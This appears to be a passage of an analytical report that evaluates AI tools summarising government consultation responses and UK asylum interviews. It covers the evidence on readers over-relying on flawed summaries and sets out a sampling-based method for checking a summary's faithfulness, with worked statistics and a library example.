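A smaller part of the same evaluation suggests that scores can differ greatly between phases. The Incubator for AI ran Consult on answers people submitted through a campaign website. In one phase, two people checked the same answers, and Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the two people. In the next phase, one person checked each answer, and Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator called the results encouraging but didn't explain the increase. A clearer list of themes or reviewers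 who made fewer changes could have caused it.

### Stable rankings and missing answers

The Incubator argues that small labelling errors matter little if they don't change how the themes rank by frequency, because officials care more about which themes are common than about exact counts. On most Scottish questions, the reviewers' corrections moved themes less than one place on average. Makinson and colleagues use the question with the fewest themes as their example, and publish how many labels reviewers added and removed for each theme. The last column below shows how many of the reviewers' final labels Consult had already found, calculated from those numbers.

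| Theme | Consult's count and rank | Reviewers' count and rank | Found by Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 (1st) | 250 (2nd) | 94% |
| B | 277 (2nd) | 329 (1st) | 79% |
| F | 53 (6th) | 71 (5th) | 59% |
| G | 41 (7th) | 57 (7th) | 63% |
| H | 11 (9th) | 12 (9th) | 92% |
| J | 6 (10th) | 10 (10th) | 50% |

No theme moved more than one place, but the two most common themes swapped. An official relying on Consult would have reported that A was the most common point, although reviewers found B in 79 more responses. Theme J was already the rarest, so it stayed in tenth place even though Consult missed half of the people who raised it. Consult did better on theme H, which was also rare, finding 11 of the 12 responses.

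In the benefits test, the Incubator for AI ranked only themes that applied to at least 5% of a question's answers, so that small changes in count would not cause large changes in rank. These 140 themes moved half a place on average. But for a question with 5,000 answers, the cut-off excludes every theme that fewer than 250 people raised, so the result does not show whether those themes were counted correctly.

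A view can also be missing from the list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers could mark a response "Other" if no theme covered its point. They did this 793 times, and Consult did it 47 times. Some of these labels were mistakes or were used to mark negative comments. But when the reviewers reread the responses, they felt that an earlier, longer list of Consult's themes had covered most of them. Those themes had disappeared when Consult condensed the list or officials edited it, and the reviewers wished they had changed less.

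Reviewers in the benefits test chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of answers, which is good evidence that the list of themes had no large gaps. But that 4.5% is about 190 answers per question, which could include a missing theme that dozens of people raised.

The benefits evaluation also compared people who did and didn't report a disability. Consult's F1 score was 0.82 for both groups, and reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers from each. This is reassuring because errors differed between groups in the Rohingya study. But the scores would still look equal if Consult missed something in disabled people's answers and reviewers accepted its labels.

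### The transport department's blind tests

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) avoids some of these problems by including blind tests, in which people and the tool analysed the same answers separately. The tool uses Google's Gemini models to propose themes in several runs, each with the answers in a different random order, and then merges the themes. After officials edit the list, several models label every answer, and a theme is assigned to an answer only if most of the models choose it. This voting improved results, though it can't correct mistakes that the models share.

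The blind tests covered 11 questions and about 9,100 answers. In the live tests, officials edited the tool's themes for 32 questions, and researchers corrected its labels on 720 answers.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main themes found | 75% of 165 | 90% of 480 |
| F1 for labelling answers | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa for labelling answers | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The difference can't all be attributed to anchoring, because the tests used different questions and the department improved the tool and upgraded its models during the live tests. The quality of the human labels also varied. Crowd workers recruited online labelled the answers to eight of the blind questions. The department's own researchers coded the answers to the other three, on which the tool's F1 scores were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.71. The average of these three scores, 0.82, is well above the overall blind score.

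The department concludes that the tool performs about as well as human experts, but much of its evidence comes from the crowd workers. On all eight of their questions, the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another, by 0.02 to 0.05 on the kappa scale. Only one blind question allows a comparison with two professional researchers. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.77, while the tool's kappa with the human coding was 0.60. This result isn't conclusive, because the researchers had the advantage of having written the list of codes together and compared their labels on only 50 answers.

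Theme generation is harder to score. In the blind tests, half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. The tool might have invented them, or found real points that people had overlooked or thought too minor to list. A model judge did the matching, so nobody knows how many unmatched themes fall into each group.

### Looking for rare themes

The transport tool also searches for what the department calls "golden insights", points that may matter to policy even if only a few people made them. This addresses a weakness of ordinary batching. Across the live tests, the tool found 90% of the 749 golden insights in the officials' final set.

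The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the department tested this feature only in live use. Officials started from the tool's list and read a random sample of answers. If the tool missed a rare point, they could add it only if it happened to be in their sample. The Department for Transport gives the example of a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, where its calculator recommends reading 120. The calculation assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. The chance of seeing a view at least once falls quickly below that level:

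| People who hold the view, out of 5,000 | Chance that a sample of 120 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 250 (5%) | over 99% |
| 50 (1%) | 70% |
| 10 (0.2%) | 22% |

Officials would therefore usually be unable to tell if the tool had missed a view held by ten people. The 749 points don't include any that nobody noticed, so the true share found could be much lower than 90%. Researchers could test this by adding ten answers that make the same unusual point to a large set and checking whether the tool reports that point.

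The tool gives a range around each theme's percentage to show how much it might vary if a different but similar group of people had responded. The range doesn't account for labelling errors. For a theme that appears in 10% of 25,600 responses, it would be about 9.6% to 10.4%, even if the model had put hundreds of answers under the wrong theme. The department had hoped to use the models' confidence scores to flag wrong labels, but the scores were almost at the maximum for every label tested, including those that reviewers judged wrong.

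### How much time and money do the tools save?

The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the total cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. Across its roughly 55 consultations a year, that would save £1.5 million to £4 million. The department estimates that the tool has so far saved £0.5 million and 15,000 hours over four projects. These figures assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously. For very large consultations, departments sometimes analyse only a sample, and in those cases the tool increases coverage but saves less money.

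The estimate that Consult is 400 times cheaper is much higher because it covers only the labelling. It comes from the early test, in which GPT-4o took three minutes to label 600 answers and a person took six hours. Officials still have to design the questions, check the themes and write the report. The Scottish officials found checking the themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues concluded the process wouldn't work for future consultations without changes.

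The UK government reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water consultation in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the pace of the other two tests, experts could check about 4,000 answers in that time.

Most of the 50,000 weren't detailed submissions either. In its summary of responses, the Independent Water Commission (2025) counts 50,114, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. One campaign supplied 970 copies of one template, which the Commission considered separately. Its policy experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This division of work was sensible, but it means the case doesn't test what happens when officials leave all the reading to a model.

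### Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate report

Ministers usually read a report rather than a table of labels. Whoever writes the report has to decide which themes to include, how to describe them and which quotations to print, and the F1 scores don't measure any of these choices. Officials working on the government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* used Consult's software on 800 responses, but the Incubator for AI found that they still had to read every response to write the full report.

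The water report shows how much can be left out after answers are labelled. One question asked what people most wanted from the water system, and 361 people who chose "other" explained their answer. The Independent Water Commission lists the top five themes, from nationalisation (19%) to regulation and accountability (9%). A theme that 25 people raised would be too small for this list, even if Consult had labelled all 25 answers correctly.

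In early 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator. Llama 2 70B and ASIC staff each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. Assessors scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The staff received 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. The assessors found that the model often missed context and nuance, and thought that using it could create more work. Llama 2 is now more than three years old and the trial was tiny, so these scores provide little evidence about current models. But ASIC tested whether the finished text would serve its reader, which the British evaluations mostly leave out.

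Canada's government used language models to help analyse more than 11,000 responses to its October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the published summary created an illusion of consensus. Accurate labelling wouldn't prevent this, because a neutral label such as "regulation" fits responses from people who want stricter AI rules as well as from people who want looser ones.

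### The legal duty to consider responses

In England, a public body that consults people has to do it fairly, and a court can overturn a decision if it didn't. The usual test comes from a 1985 case about Brent council's plans to close and merge schools, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. The Supreme Court endorsed its four requirements, known as the Gunning principles, in a 2014 case against Haringey council:

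- The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently.
- It must allow enough time for this.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes the decision.

AI analysis mainly affects the last requirement. DSIT acknowledged legal concerns in its official record of Consult about ensuring that responses are still "appropriately read and considered", and said it was working through them with lawyers.

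Decision-makers don't have to read every response. Ministers have always relied on officials' summaries, and the Court of Appeal accepted this in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. But a minister can't weigh what the summary leaves out, and some facts are so important that a decision made without them is unlawful. By this reasoning, using a model to sort responses isn't unlawful in itself, but the important points must still reach the decision-maker, just as they must when people do the sorting.

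Counting themes isn't enough to meet that duty, because a consultation isn't a vote. Suppose one engineer points out that a proposed road scheme would block the only ambulance route to a hospital. A tool could correctly label the response "traffic concerns", along with 600 complaints about congestion. The minister might read that 12% of respondents were worried about traffic. The label, count and ranking would all be right, but nobody would have considered the engineer's point. The Department for Transport notes that a more common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision. Its search for golden insights could help if it finds the response and an official reads it.

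A model could also help a department meet the duty of conscientious consideration. People get tired, skip answers and sometimes analyse only a sample, whereas both British tools process every response. A person who glanced at 50,000 answers for a few seconds each would not be considering them well. Software can also group identical campaign letters, which leaves officials more time for the responses that contain new evidence.

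In May 2025, the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations. Officials would not review every response, but they would still check the themes and could search the answers. Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the government's *Innovation and prototyping*, and a wider roll-out is planned for 2027. If someone challenges a resulting decision, the department will need evidence of what the minister knew about the responses, which an average F1 score can't provide.

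## What happens when decisions rest on the summary alone?

A faulty summary does little harm if its reader notices the fault before acting on it. Researchers have tested how often readers notice such faults, mostly using videos, articles and product reviews. The best-documented real case comes from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide whether applicants can stay.

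### How often do readers open the source?

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the US and UK factual questions about news videos, such as which gallery of the Louvre thieves had broken into. One group had only the videos. The others could also question an AI assistant that was based on Gemini 3 Flash and had processed the same videos. Participants could watch as much or as little as they liked, and no video was longer than five minutes.

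People who had only the videos watched the relevant part before giving 75% of their answers. When the assistant was available, 42% of answers came from asking it without opening any video, and 26% came from watching the relevant part without asking it. Most of the rest involved a mixture of the two. People relied on the assistant more as the test went on.

This worked well while the assistant was right. In the last of three rounds, the researchers secretly told one group's assistant to give plausible wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers for videos of one to five minutes.

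| What people had | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and an accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a misleading assistant | 81% | about 20% |

People who skipped the video were far better off with the accurate assistant than with no assistant, and far worse off with the misleading one. They couldn't tell which one they had, and average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. Some people became suspicious, as the share of answers they checked against the video after asking the assistant rose from 10% to 14% for the longer videos and from 8% to 16% for the shorter ones.

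The test was harsher than ordinary use. The misleading assistant was wrong more than 90% of the time, right after two rounds of being reliable, and paid participants had little reason to spend extra time checking what it said about the Louvre. An official deciding someone's future has more reason to check, but also has much more material to go through than a one-minute video.

The assistant also gave wrong answers, which a suspicious reader can look up. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no statement to check, and even physicians missed most omissions in AI-drafted messages.

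### Sceptical readers are influenced too

Telling people to distrust AI summaries may not help much. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside a product's user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and mostly sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary had more influence than the reviews about twice as often as participants ranked it higher, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful.

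This makes it risky to evaluate a summarising tool by asking users whether it influenced them. They may honestly say no and be wrong.

### A wrong summary can change what people remember

Seeing the source first doesn't fully protect people from a misleading summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later read either an accurate or a misleading AI-written summary, and then took a memory test. Those who read the misleading summary were much less likely to remember the event correctly.

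According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animated clip of a car approaching either a stop sign or a yield sign (the American give-way sign). One or two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and were then asked which sign had been in the clip. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those with the accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those with the misleading one.

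There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. If about half of the participants read each version, 44.8% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The comparison group had just read the right answer, so the 39-point gap measures the difference between a right summary and a wrong one. The harm compared with reading no summary could be smaller. Some people may have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the summary more, though a decision based on their answer would be equally wrong.

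The effect was no weaker when people knew AI had written the summary, or when they trusted AI less, according to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. This fits the finding about sceptical shoppers.

Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise the clips, and 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. This result doesn't carry over to interviews, because a model has to recognise a collision from moving images, whereas an interview transcript describes events in words. For the memory test, the researchers edited the summaries to include the wrong sign instead of using these omissions.

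Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can alter people's accounts of events, and the effect extends beyond video. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Most groups then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. People formed more false memories of the article when the chatbot included false details in the conversation.

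The memory effect concerns people who conducted an interview and later return to it through a summary. Unlike Sim's participants, they can reopen the source if they think they need to. A manager who never read the survey answers has no memory of them to distort and will believe the summary.

Many asylum caseworkers are in this position. In a 2025 survey published in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which, as the name suggests, the person who interviews a claimant also decides the claim. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, monitors the Home Office's asylum work.

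### The asylum pilot

Someone who claims asylum in the UK is interviewed about what they fear in their own country, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns it into a short document for the caseworker. The Home Office has said publicly only that the tool uses a large language model, but Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, identifies the model as GPT-4o, released in 2024.

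The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024 of a tool that summarises transcripts. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies an average of about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

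The caseworkers logged their own times for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Fifteen people took part at a time, so the comparison depends heavily on how those individuals worked. The Home Office chose the two participating offices because they were available. The 23 minutes is a reasonable first estimate of the time saved, but the true saving could be quite different.

The Home Office also had reviewers check the quality of some of the decisions. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and none of the reasons for failure involved the tool. The evaluation doesn't include the number of decisions checked. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half had passed, the pass rates would have had to differ by around 11 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, so a smaller but serious drop in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

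A bigger problem with applying this result to live use is that the test of decision quality covered only summaries that had passed an expert check. During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The test therefore didn't measure how the removed summaries would have affected caseworkers' decisions.

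Users were fairly positive. In the survey after the first pilot, 77% of the 26 respondents felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using it. However, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) weren't fully confident in it. In later interviews, nobody felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but the shoppers in *First Impressions* underestimated the influence of what they read.

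Some caseworkers complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider this later. Without references, a caseworker who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages to check it. Some interviewees said this was why the tool saved them little time.

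### What later checks found

The tool became available to caseworkers everywhere in April 2026. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, gave Parliament slightly conflicting accounts of the launch in two written answers published on 28 April. He stated in one (*Asylum*, Norris, 2026) that the tool had become operational the day before, and in the other that it was "not yet fully operational".

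Home Office specialists have since checked a sample of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results, which became public through a freedom of information request. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. The published figures don't account for the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise concerns go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had gone through it failed.

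The failure rate depends on how these cases count:

| Way of counting | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| The same, leaving out the unexplained 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| The same, treating all 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Failed the second review, if all 56 came from the 203 | 30 of 203 | 15% |

If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the first-check failure rate for all summaries would probably be between about 17% and 28%. But the Home Office hasn't published how it chose them. If specialists looked mainly at summaries that seemed doubtful, the overall rate would be lower. If they chose short, simple interviews, it would be higher.

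Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, points out that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. The raw rate is higher, but the specialists may have used a different standard. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In the later checks, according to the disclosure quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview.

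The marking form has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A low relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail. Some omissions probably lead to failures anyway, because a specialist might mark a summary as not useful if it omits something vital. But a summary could leave out a claimant's second arrest, describe everything else accurately, and pass as a useful introduction to the case. The 22% is therefore a poor guide to how often summaries omit something that matters.

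### Why sampling can't protect each claimant

A sample can show how often the tool fails without finding most of the failures. Random checks catch faulty summaries only in proportion to how many summaries they cover. If caseworkers had received 10,000 summaries and 22% were faulty, the specialists would have found 45 of about 2,200 faulty summaries.

Nobody outside the Home Office knows how many summaries the tool produced between April and July. Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of them. Illingworth gets a similar figure by assuming 17,515 cases a month for four months, or about 70,000 summaries. That total seems too high, because the tool had been operational for only about three months by the end of July, and Tuckett reports that the whole backlog of undecided claims fell below 50,000 in November 2025. The monthly figure may include cases at other stages. The share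 checked could therefore be well above 0.3%, but most claimants would still be unprotected.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 1,000 summaries had gone out, a failure rate of 22% would mean about 220 faulty ones. We can't tell from the number of reports whether caseworkers missed the faults, as the reader experiments would suggest, or noticed many of them and didn't bother to report them, especially when a summary was merely unhelpful.

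### Do caseworkers still read everything?

The Home Office's main reply is that caseworkers never read only the summary. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

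If every caseworker reads the full transcript carefully, an omission in the summary matters much less. But the 23-minute saving measured in the pilot was in the time people spent reviewing transcripts. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

That doesn't quite follow, because caseworkers may look at a transcript more than once. Someone who interviewed the claimant or has already read the whole transcript could use the summary as a reminder instead of going back to the transcript. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. A rough calculation also suggests that 49 minutes can be enough to read a whole transcript once. A two-hour interview through an interpreter might produce 9,000 words in English, which would take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

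The same average could also arise if some caseworkers never opened the transcript, which would be worse. If two-thirds of them spent the usual 72 minutes on it and one-third didn't open it, the average would be 48 minutes, almost exactly what the pilot found. To distinguish this from a group in which everyone read the transcript once, the Home Office would need to publish how the times were spread, or records of which documents caseworkers opened.

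Working conditions make skipping more tempting. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered Tuckett's survey questions, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% its quality and 11% both. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. The summarising tool didn't cause these problems, since the findings predate its national launch and only six caseworkers in the survey had used it, but it has arrived in offices where saving 23 minutes is valuable.

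How well the safeguard works depends on how many people follow the rule. This table assumes that there are 1,000 claims, that 22% of the summaries are faulty, and that caseworkers are equally likely to skip the transcript whether or not the summary is faulty.

| Caseworkers who read the full transcript | Claims decided from a faulty summary without a full reading |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2 |
| 90% | 22 |
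| 67% | 73 |

Many of these faults wouldn't change the decision, but an asylum case can depend on small details. Suppose a claimant describes arrests in 2018 and 2019, the summary mentions only 2019, and the claimant's written statement mentions only 2018. A caseworker who relies on the summary could see a contradiction that isn't there and doubt the whole account. Even people who read the transcript may read it less critically after the summary has shaped their expectations.

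Norris also pointed to the Home Office's quality checks, which include a question about whether the caseworker considered all the documents. According to Tuckett, the target for routine checks is 2% of decisions. A checker can see from a decision letter which facts the caseworker mentioned, but can't easily tell whether the caseworker read a passage that the letter leaves out.

Caseworkers also make serious mistakes without AI. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, 40% had significant faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong. The target was 75% satisfactory, and the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Inspectors who examined case files found that some caseworkers recorded and assessed the relevant facts poorly. A reliable summary might help tired caseworkers remember those facts. The pilot showed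 no such improvement, but it was too small to rule one out.

### The person who could spot the mistake

Claimants know what they said, so they are well placed to notice what a summary leaves out. According to Illingworth, they can ask for corrections to the interview record but don't see the summary. Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" that AI has been used in considering their claim.

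Someone refused asylum can usually appeal, but the refusal letter won't necessarily show that a mistake began in a summary. The Home Office might not learn from the mistake either. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to send caseworking units data on appeal results since changing computer systems, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Even a claimant who wins an appeal may have waited many months for a decision that a correct summary could have helped the Home Office get right the first time.

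Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion on the tools, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, and published it in March 2026, before the national launch. Caseworkers have to consider all the facts that bear on whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. The lawyers are mainly concerned that the tool may leave out some of those facts because it writes new text instead of indexing the transcript. They also note that the Home Office hasn't explained how it measured accuracy in the pilot, and that the 9% could include invented content, ordinary summarising mistakes, or both.

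According to Open Rights Group, the opinion concludes that the Home Office's failure to follow the government's own guidance on AI is likely to be unlawful. It also raises a possible breach of data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal information. These are arguments by a campaign group's lawyers, based on what was public at the time, not a court ruling. The Home Office's strongest answer is the requirement to read all the evidence. As with ministers' duty to consider consultation responses, much would depend on what the decision-maker had in mind when deciding.

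These arguments are hard to test because much of the evidence is secret. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on disputes over freedom of information, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the Home Office could withhold requested information about its evaluation of the pilots. It found that the information concerned the making of government policy and that people had supplied some of it in confidence. The Home Office hasn't published the tool's prompt either. Open Rights Group reports that there are no plans for an independent audit.

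The Chief Inspector's office may inspect the summarising tool. Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED's reporting, says the office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The office wouldn't confirm which topics it was considering, but mentioned its earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of the Home Office's other asylum tool, which searches policy documents, "were varied". The office has not yet published an assessment of the summarising tool.

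### What about companies?

Most of what the public knows about the asylum tool came from parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Private companies face neither, and a company that misjudges its customers because of a bad summary has little reason to disclose it. Evidence on business decisions is therefore scarce and mostly indirect.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes the closest experiment, run at the University of California, San Diego. In it, 83.7% of people would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. At least three in ten people would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the reviews instead.

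A product team that reads a summary of customer interviews could be swayed in the same way and approve a feature it would have rejected after reading the full interviews. But the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Saying you would buy something doesn't commit you to buying it, whereas a team usually discusses a decision and can compare the summary with sales figures and complaints. Those sources may expose a false claim about what customers do, but they are less useful for finding out why customers do it, which is often the purpose of the interviews.

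Some mistakes would never be noticed. If the employer in the office example paid for the travel subsidy, staff would probably be pleased, and managers would have no reason to suspect an error. The three people who reported access problems would know that nothing had changed, but not whether managers had read and ignored their comments or never seen them.

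## How can a summary be checked and made more faithful?

The employer can compare the summary with the comments because it has both, unlike the employees who reported access problems. When there are too many comments to read in full, six checks, done in order, cover most of the faults. The checks require an ID number for every respondent and a table of the themes the model assigned to each answer.

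### Search for every quotation

Software should first search the source for the exact text of each quotation. This takes seconds but flags harmless differences, such as a capital letter, so quotations that fail need a looser search, and a person should check any that still fail. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched character for character, and another 23.9% matched when the software ignored case and formatting. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the software should search for the text on each side and confirm that both parts come from the same answer.

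The search should cover only respondents' words, so that an interviewer's question isn't mistaken for an answer. It should also confirm that the ID beside each quotation belongs to the person who said it. These steps catch invented, altered and misattributed quotations.

Quotation checks don't detect when a genuine quotation is too weak to support a claim, or show which passages the model left out. When Parkington and colleagues compared GPT-4o's quotations with the passages researchers had picked from the same interviews, 44% of the researchers' passages appeared in neither of the model's two analyses.

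### Trace a sample of claims

Next, someone splits the report into single claims, picks some at random and looks for evidence of each in the source. The checker decides whether the source supports all of a claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicts it. Two of Zhang's researchers separately judged 70 clinical claims in this way, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85. Checkers will probably disagree more about opinions than about medical guidelines.

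Recording what went wrong in partly supported claims is helpful. Zhang's team looked for added details, stronger wording ("must" for "should"), findings extended to a wider group of people, and links presented as causes. A claim can be true but have the wrong passage attached, so the checker should search the rest of the source before calling it unsupported.

The number of claims to check depends on how rare a fault the organisation wants to find. If a share *p* of claims is unsupported, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims includes none of them is

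(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Unsupported claims | Chance of finding none in 20 | In 60 | In 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

Finding no faults in 20 claims is weak evidence that a summary is faithful, because a check of that size would miss a 5% fault rate more than a third of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible fault rate after a check that finds no faults is 3 divided by the number of claims checked, which is 15% for 20 claims and 5% for 60. This formula assumes a long report. If a report has only 40 claims, it is simpler to check them all.

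The checker has to choose sentences from the summary at random, because conclusions added by the AI often sound sensible and a checker who looks for suspicious sentences will miss them. Someone should also check every recommendation and every claim the decision depends on. Those results should stay out of the estimated fault rate, since these claims may be more likely to be faulty than the rest.

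### Start from the answers

Tracing claims can't reveal answers that were left out of the summary. For the third check, someone reads a random sample of answers, writes down the main points of each, and only then looks for them in the summary. Anyone who sees the summary first may read its themes into the answers, much as reviewers tended to accept the labels Consult showed them.

A summary can represent an answer without quoting it. For example, a summary represents the answer "The last bus leaves at seven" if it mentions trouble getting home in the evening, but not if it reports only that some people oppose evening opening.

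This check finds common omissions and lost meaning. By the same formula, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including a view held by 5% of people, but only a 45% chance of including one held by 1%.

### Plant a rare view

Rare views need a different test, in which the analyst adds a few invented views to a copy of the data and runs the whole analysis on it. Each invented view should appear in several answers spread through the file, with different wording each time. If a view disappears, the analyst records whether that happened when the model drafted the themes, merged them or wrote the report.

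The planted answers should resemble real ones in length and style so that they don't stand out. Adding them only to a copy of the data keeps them out of the real results. Because the test is small, the tool could still be leaving out up to 45% of similar views even if all five planted views appear in the summary.

### Repeat the run and recount

The fifth check is to run the analysis again with the same prompt and settings, ideally with the answers in a new order. Themes that appear in only one run, or whose counts change a lot between runs, need a closer look. Repeating the run won't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

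Using a second model can reveal gaps that rerunning the first would miss. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11 interviews and 219 online comments about cancer drug trials separately by hand, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with DeepSeek R1. Seven themes appeared in all three analyses. Only DeepSeek identified a lack of clinical data as a theme, only Gemini identified a lack of information sources, and only the researchers identified patients' recognition of the trials' medical value.

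Finally, a script recounts every quantity in the report. It counts each person once per theme and compares the total with the report's number or, where the report uses a word such as "most", with a written definition of that word. This catches bad arithmetic and misused quantity words but not wrong theme labels. When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on the disability benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. If the reviewers were right, the uncorrected counts were mostly too low.

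The checker can also assign themes to the answers read for the third check, without seeing the model's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels will show which themes the model tends to overcount or undercount.

### 500 answers about library hours

Suppose a library service asks residents about moving some opening hours from the morning to the evening. It receives 500 answers, averaging 40 words each. A model sorts them into 12 themes and writes a report with 120 claims, 24 quotations and 45 numbers or quantity words. The results and hours of checking below are invented, and the hours assume that tracing a claim takes three minutes and assessing an answer takes two.

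| Check | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for all 24 quotations | 0.5 | One joins remarks by two people |
| Trace 60 claims | 3 | Two are too broad, and nobody asked for the "mobile library" in a third |
| Read 60 answers | 2 | Two people say the last bus leaves before closing time, which the report omits |
| Plant five views, each in four answers | 1.5 | Three reach the list of themes and two reach the report |
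| Repeat the run twice | 1 | Ten of the 12 themes appear every time |
| Recount all 45 quantities | 1 | "Most oppose the plan" is wrong, because 235 people (47%) do |

The checks take nine hours. Three faults in the 60 traced claims suggest about three more in the 60 that nobody traced, so the service should spend another three hours checking those. A search for "bus" and "get home" shows that 11 people raised the transport problem, which is enough to make it a separate theme. The planted views suggest that the report may also have lost other points made by only a few people.

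### When checking takes longer than the analysis

Nine hours is too long for this survey. In the early test of GPT-4o on a past consultation, a person labelled 600 answers in six hours. At that rate, 500 would take five hours. Reading all 20,000 words would take about 80 minutes, less time than assessing the sample of 60. With a set this small, someone should read everything, search for the quotations and recount the numbers.

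With more answers, the six checks become faster than labelling by hand, because the samples don't have to grow with the data. Labelling 5,000 answers by hand would take 50 hours at the same pace, while the checks would still take roughly nine, or somewhat longer if claims were harder to trace. The checks start to save time at about 900 answers, counting only the labelling time.

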